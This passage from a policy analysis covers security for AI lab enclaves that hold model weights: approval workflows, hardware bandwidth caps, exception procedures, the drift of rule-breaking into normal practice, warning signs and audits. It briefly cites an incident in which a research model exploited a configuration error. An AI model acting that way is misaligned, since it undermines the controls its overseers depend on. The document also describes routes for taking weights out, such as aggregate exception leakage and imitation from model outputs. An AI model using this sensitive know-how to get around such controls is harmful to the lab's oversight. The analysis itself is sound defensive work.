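| Transfers in | 7 | 4 |
| Transfers out | 6 | 4 |
| Human approvals | 13 | 3 |
| Hours spent on approvals | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| Total working hours | 25.8 | 6.3 |

The better design cuts the task from more than three days to less than one, mostly because it needs fewer approvals. If each approval still took 89 minutes, the task would take about 9.5 hours with the better design. If the poor design had enough extra reviewers to cut each approval to 24 minutes, the task would still take nearly 12 hours.

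The example favours the better design by assuming that someone anticipated most of the questions. If the failure report and the signed tool didn't help, she would have to write six new programs, and the task would take about 13 hours. If the bug also didn't appear on the small model, she would learn little from testing on it. Even in a well-designed enclave, such rare faults will put researchers under strong pressure to work around the rules, and they tend to be the faults that stop expensive training runs.

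### Why the cap should be in hardware

A software limit is a setting that an engineer with the right permissions can raise late at night to rescue a training run, then forget to lower. To loosen a properly built hardware cap, she would have to get a faster part and install it with a second authorized person present. That takes long enough for someone to ask why, and the change is hard to hide. OpenAI's September incident, in which a research model exploited a configuration error, also shows how much can depend on one setting.

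More generally, an intruder who takes over the enclave's software can change a software limit but can't make a fixed-speed hardware link run faster. NIST describes the physical platform as the first layer of security, which helps people trust the controls above it.

However, the label on the equipment is weak evidence of how much data can leave. If staff can change a device's speed from a control panel, it offers little more protection than a software limit, and installing a second link beside the first doubles the cap. The lab can check the actual limit by sending dummy data through every link at once and measuring how much gets out. The draft already calls for regular tests like this but lets each lab decide how often to run them.

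A hardware cap is also hard to change if the lab sets it at the wrong level. A cap that is too tight will push people towards using drives, which the cap can't control. A lab could first run a software limit for a month or two to learn what the work requires, much as Anthropic learned about its own data flows from its preliminary limits, and then order the hardware.

Even a well-chosen cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out or remembering a design, and it applies equally to harmful and harmless answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that someone who can query a model may eventually work out its architecture or approximate weights, or use its answers to train an imitation.

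Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that experts' views on whether a thief could recover a model's weights from its answers alone ranged from trivial to mathematically impossible. He thought the best argument against it was that nobody can recover 10 trillion bits from a billion bits of output. A cap on output strengthens that argument, but it does less to stop a thief from training another model to imitate the original, which doesn't require an exact copy. A cap of 340 megabytes a day would still let out 31 billion tokens in a year. The lab therefore also has to limit and monitor how many questions each account asks.

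Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, would make them harder to read. Nevo was enthusiastic about it but warned that it doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked it fourth in importance among areas for further work, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Both rankings suggest the technology is unfinished. Until it improves, the lab will depend heavily on the cap, and its managers can still replace the hardware with something faster.

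## Handling exceptions, incentives and early signs of erosion

A manager who wants a faster link will probably ask for an exception before ordering new hardware. The forecasts give a lab at least a 90 percent chance of granting a standing exception within 90 days, so the lab should decide how to handle requests before the enclave opens. Otherwise the first urgent request will set the precedent, and it may well come at night from a team whose training run has stopped.

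*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lab could protect the research ideas behind its models. At the highest security level it describes, strict constraints "are not open to exceptions", even if systems are down. Without an exception procedure, attackers have none to exploit, for example by causing an outage and then asking for emergency access. That is a good argument for allowing no exceptions to a few rules, such as the air gap and two-person approval for moving weights. If no rule allowed exceptions, staff with urgent work would often have no approved way to do it.

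### Running the process

Anyone whose work is blocked by the transfer rules should be able to request an exception. If only managers can ask, the lab won't hear about the problems that managers prefer to solve quietly. An AI agent could draft a request, but a named person should submit it and take responsibility for it.

Choosing who decides on exceptions is harder. A decision-maker close to the work, like the group leaders at wartime Los Alamos, understands the request but may face the same deadline that prompted it, while a distant one is slower and may refuse something harmless. A reasonable split is for a security reviewer and a technical lead from another team to decide small requests together, and for the head of security and a custodian to decide anything that moves weights or exceeds the cap. Nobody should approve a request from their own team. NIST also suggests rotating the people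 who share dual authorization, to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation would also separate engineers who have got used to approving each other's requests without reading them.

The record of each exception should include:

- who is asking, for what task, and which rule the task would break
- what data will leave, how much a day, and by which route
- which approved routes the person tried, and why they failed
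- who approved the request, and when each of them opened and signed it
- the end date, and what the lab will build or change so that nobody needs the exception again

The last item has a precedent on SIPRNet. Contractors who lacked the required monitoring software had to submit a plan for installing it. The Defense Security Service then gave them interim approval and considered full approval only after they completed the plan.

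NIST's catalogue has a similar rule for external telecommunications links. It requires organizations to document why each exception is needed and for how long, review exceptions at set intervals, and remove those no longer needed. Under a SIPRNet rule, STIG Viewer's *V-251381* (2024), a site must also get an amended connection approval before putting an exception into effect. For emergencies, a lab could let two people on duty grant a 24-hour exception and have someone who wasn't on duty review it the next working day.

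### What an end date does to the total

Suppose a lab grants ten new exceptions a month. If none expires, it has 120 after a year. If each lasts 90 days, or about three months, and teams renew a quarter of them each time, the total settles near 40:

exceptions in force = new exceptions a month × months per approval ÷ (1 − share renewed) = 10 × 3 ÷ 0.75 = 40

The result depends heavily on the renewal share, as the table shows. All its figures are illustrative.

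| Share renewed each time | In force after a year | In force in the long run | Long-run share more than a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 40 | Under 1% |
| 50% | 56 | 60 | 6% |
| 75% | 82 | 120 | 32% |
| 90% | 103 | 300 | 66% |
| No expiry | 120 | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

If 90 percent of exceptions are renewed, the end date does little more than make people fill in a form every three months, and most of the exceptions on the list are permanent in practice.

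Someone also has to add up the data that all the exceptions let out. Suppose each one lets a team carry an extra 10 megabytes a day out on a drive, which a reviewer might consider trivial. Forty exceptions would release 400 megabytes a day, more than the 340-megabyte cap. A thief who could use the cap and every exception would need less than six months, instead of a year, to take the compressed weights. With 120 exceptions, it would take less than three months.

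No individual approver would notice how much extra data the exceptions allow in total. A senior person with no responsibility for release dates should therefore review that total every month, hold it to a fixed budget, and have the authority to refuse renewals.

### How rule-breaking becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. *Out of this world*, an article on what surgeons can learn from NASA, recounts that engineers knew the shuttle's O-ring seals were eroding but accepted the erosion because nothing had yet gone wrong. Researchers in an enclave would get even less warning, because a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. A team could use a shadow channel for years, have weights stolen through it and still believe it was harmless.

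Malice is rarely why people depart from rules. John Banja applied Vaughan's account to healthcare. As *Adverse Moral Selection* summarises his work, serious departures from standards persist for years, typically under pressure to perform, until staff no longer see them as wrong. Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher, traced such pressure to policymakers and managers. In his model, as *It's time to step it up* describes it, their decisions affect what happens on the shop floor, where staff who have to save time and effort drift towards the limit of what is safe, often without knowing where it is.

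Colleagues then spread the habit. In *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, pharmacy staff often found it easier to copy others than to insist on the procedure. One dispenser said that when you see a colleague break a rule, "you think oh that's alright". Some temporary pharmacists who moved between shops followed the local staff instead of reading each company's procedures. Engineers on loan to an enclave team might do the same.

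Small breaches may encourage more of them, but a lab that punished every one would often be punishing people who were trying to get their work done. *'Broken hospital windows'* cites an experiment in which academics littered more when their common room was already untidy, even with an observer present. But it also reports that small violations in hospitals are remarkably common and usually bring some other benefit, such as efficiency.

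Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006) offer a better guide in *Violations and migrations in health care*. They point out that violations can indicate a safe system, because people can only violate constraints that exist. A lab with an enclave will therefore record more violations than a lab with hardly any rules, so the count alone is a poor measure of security. Because nobody can eliminate violations, they recommend managing them by relaxing some constraints, strengthening checks among colleagues and restraining dangerous individuals. This advice comes from medicine, where nobody is searching for shortcuts to exploit, so a lab facing foreign intelligence services can tolerate fewer violations.

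### Who should pay for delay

Researchers lose time when reviews are slow, but by default that loss doesn't appear in the security team's budget, so the team's head has little reason to hire more reviewers. In the queue example, adding a fifth reviewer cut the mean wait from 69 minutes to 7. Over 90 requests, that saves about 93 hours a day, worth $9,300 at the assumed $100 an hour, which is several times what a reviewer is likely to cost. The real saving is smaller because researchers can do other things while they wait, but it is probably still large enough to justify the hire.

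A published response time, such as an answer to nine in ten routine requests within an hour, would give the security team a reason to ask for more staff. But reviewers might meet the target by skimming requests, or by returning them for trivial corrections to restart the clock. Staff with a quota of AI queries padded their numbers in a similar way. The lab could have a second person recheck one approval in 20, plant a few requests that reviewers ought to refuse, and measure response time until the researcher has a usable answer. With those checks, a response target seems better than leaving researchers to put up with delays. This is a judgement, because the interviews linking slow support to workarounds come from ordinary companies rather than AI labs.

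Managers' targets should also allow for time lost to the rules. The debugging task in the poorly designed enclave took 19 hours of approvals, so a team with four such tasks in a quarter loses about two working weeks. If the release date doesn't allow for that loss, the manager has to make up the time by adding overtime, cutting testing or ignoring a workaround. Managers may pad the allowance and blame the enclave for unrelated delays, but the lab can limit this by calculating the allowance from the review desk's measured waits. The lab should also avoid judging managers by how many workarounds their teams report, because that would mainly teach teams not to report them.

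### Reporting one's own workaround

A researcher who admits to a workaround often reveals a route that the lab's monitoring has missed. US aviation has encouraged similar admissions since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report a violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. But most workarounds are deliberate, so a lab that copied this rule exactly would protect almost none of the researchers it needs to hear from.

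Extending protection to researchers who report their own deliberate breaches weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, a workaround cost a researcher $25 in effort and $50 in expected punishment. If she could use it, report it and escape punishment, only the $25 would remain, and shorter delays would tempt her. The lab has to decide whether the information from these reports is worth more than the lost deterrence. It probably is when staff think they have only a 1 percent chance of getting caught, because the threat of punishment wasn't deterring many of them anyway.

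Protection from punishment could cover the first report of each route around the transfer rules, if the person reports it within a week of using it and before the lab finds it. Anyone who keeps using the route after the lab has told staff to stop loses that protection. It should never cover taking weights out of the enclave, giving material to outsiders, falsifying records or pressing a colleague to join in. Even when the lab punishes nobody, it has to treat the data as exposed, find the copies and check whether an intruder used the route.

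*Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* argues that investigators should establish how common a practice is before they treat it as one person's error. If half a team used the unregistered drive, punishing only the member who mentioned it would be unfair and would silence the rest.

### Executives and star researchers

Exempting senior people is appealing because their time is expensive and a star researcher may leave for a competitor over a rule she finds absurd. Oppenheimer's colloquium shows that a concession to elite researchers can be useful and last for years.

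But the colloquium was open to scientists generally, whereas a private exemption shows everyone else that the rule is negotiable. Executives' accounts are attractive targets for intruders, and few executives need direct access to weights to run a company. The lab should therefore grant exceptions based on the task, never on rank. If an executive overrules a refusal, the lab should send the record to the board and the outside auditor.

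The custodian also has to be able to refuse transfers. *Out of this world* credits NASA with encouraging anyone, whatever their seniority, to raise safety concerns, and contrasts this with the steep hierarchies of operating theatres. NASA still flew Challenger with seals its engineers knew were eroding, so encouragement isn't enough. A custodian whose pay and promotion depend on the executive she refuses needs formal protection.

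### Signs to watch

*Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, an article on drift in healthcare, observes that investigators of major accidents always seem to find early warning signals afterwards. Recognising them beforehand is harder, because each sign has an innocent explanation. Setting thresholds before the enclave opens helps, because nobody has a deadline to meet yet. The thresholds in the table are judgements, and a lab should adjust them after its first few months.

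| Sign | How it can mislead | Redesign the process when |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting times | The average falls if people leave the queue or reviewers skim | More than 5% of requests wait over two hours, two weeks running |
| Renewals | A team can let an exception lapse and submit it again as new | Teams renew over half of expiring exceptions, or any one exception twice |
| Emergency use | Faults cluster in bad weeks, and no use at all may mean staff have another route | One team uses it three times in a quarter |
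| Repeated blocked attempts | One faulty program can retry thousands of times, and a fall may mean staff have learned to avoid the monitor | Five people attempt the same kind of transfer in a month |
| A sudden fall in requests | Better tools, abandoned research and a shadow channel all look alike | Requests fall by a third in a month and nobody can explain it |
| Staff surveys | People may fear exposure, or no longer think of the practice as a workaround | A tenth of staff know of an unapproved route |
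| Exempt systems | One broad approval can cover many systems | More than 10% of systems hold an exception |

The waiting threshold is meant to trigger early. In the queue example, the lab would cross it at about 85 requests a day, when the mean wait is still 33 minutes, and five more requests a day would double that wait. The renewal threshold should produce a manageable number of cases. If teams renew a quarter of exceptions each time, one in 16 reaches a second renewal, which makes seven or eight cases a year.

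The lab should count the people and tasks behind blocked transfers rather than the number of attempts. NIST tells organizations to audit which users sent outgoing traffic that was blocked as a threat to other systems. The lab can use the same log to find where an approved route is missing. If five people try to send out the same kind of chart, they probably need a tool for it. The lab should talk to anyone who tries five different routes on a Sunday night.

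When a threshold is crossed, a named manager should have to respond within, say, 30 days by adding reviewers, building a tool or openly changing the rule for everyone. The exception desk can't be the only remedy, because the problem showed up there.

A fall in exception requests is the hardest sign to interpret. The odds method used for the forecasts can help. Suppose a forecaster gives the interpretability team a 25 percent chance of having a shadow channel, or odds of 1 to 3. Requests then halve in a month. If she thinks such a fall is three times as likely with a channel as without one, the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. She then learns that the team used a new signed tool often enough to account for the missing requests. If she thinks this level of use is six times as likely without a channel as with one, the odds drop to 1 to 6, or about 14 percent. The lab therefore needs to record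 tool use as well as exception requests.

Surveys can miss problems even when everyone answers honestly. Hospital staff in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* were unsure whether to raise a problem once it had become normal where they worked. One described a clinician from elsewhere who found the process for obtaining blood oddly loose and said that people come to accept such things after a while. New employees are therefore worth interviewing in their first weeks. For everyone else, asking what they did the last time they needed to move data out works better than asking whether they break rules.

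A coin toss can protect staff who are asked whether they know of an unapproved transfer route. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers yes on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails, so nobody can tell what an individual yes means. If 60 percent say yes, heads account for about 50 points. The other 10 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20 percent of staff know of an unapproved route. With 200 respondents, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 6 and 34 percent, so the method works for a whole lab but not for a single team, which has too few people.

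### What an outside auditor should see

A lab under pressure can move its own thresholds, much as Anthropic narrowed its written standard shortly before announcing that it had met it. An outsider who sees the changes makes that harder to do quietly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, includes records of governance decisions, staff interviews and information on past incidents in what auditors would get. For an enclave, the auditor should also see:

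- every exception request, including refusals and emergencies, and the total data they released
- the times at which reviewers opened and approved a random sample
- blocked attempts by team, without names
- each threshold, any change to it, and what the lab did after crossing it
- the results of sending dummy data through every link

*Compliance and initiative* describes how operators making radioactive medicines had added their own practices to the official procedure, such as making grooves in certain vials. It warns that audits are good at finding deviations but can miss the gap between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it. Instead of relying only on paperwork, the auditor should therefore choose a real task and sit beside the researcher while she does it.

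A thief could also use the exception log to find where the enclave is weakest, so the auditor should read it on site. The lab could still publish the number of exceptions and the share of exempt systems, so that outsiders could check forecasts they otherwise couldn't.

### The cost to trust and privacy

Under the SL5 draft, monitoring increases with a person's access. Thiergart and colleagues prescribe periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest clearance tiers, and intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems at the highest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further at their fourth level, adding rules on disclosing relationships and using social media, and screening staff as they leave secure workspaces. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures are costly, but disagreed about whether the security was worth it.

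Personnel files are the most sensitive source. NIST cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with colleagues, but it warns that using these files raises serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers. In an enclave, a researcher who complains loudly that the transfer rules are ruining her work is disgruntled, but she is also giving the lab the information it needs to fix the rules. If the lab adds complaints and exception requests to her insider-risk file, she and her colleagues will learn to keep quiet.

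The lab should therefore separate the data it gives to people redesigning the process from the data it gives to investigators. The people redesigning the process need counts by team and task, without names. Investigators should get names only for a stated reason and with a second person's approval. The lab should also delete routine logs on a published schedule. These limits will sometimes slow an investigation. A thief might also pose as a frustrated colleague, so complaining shouldn't exempt anyone from an inquiry based on other evidence.

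Some checks are less intrusive because they don't require anyone to read a colleague's messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend mandatory holidays and rotating duties, since irregularities tend to surface when the usual person is away. A stand-in who asks about an unlabelled drive in a drawer, for example, may find a shadow channel that the monitoring software missed.
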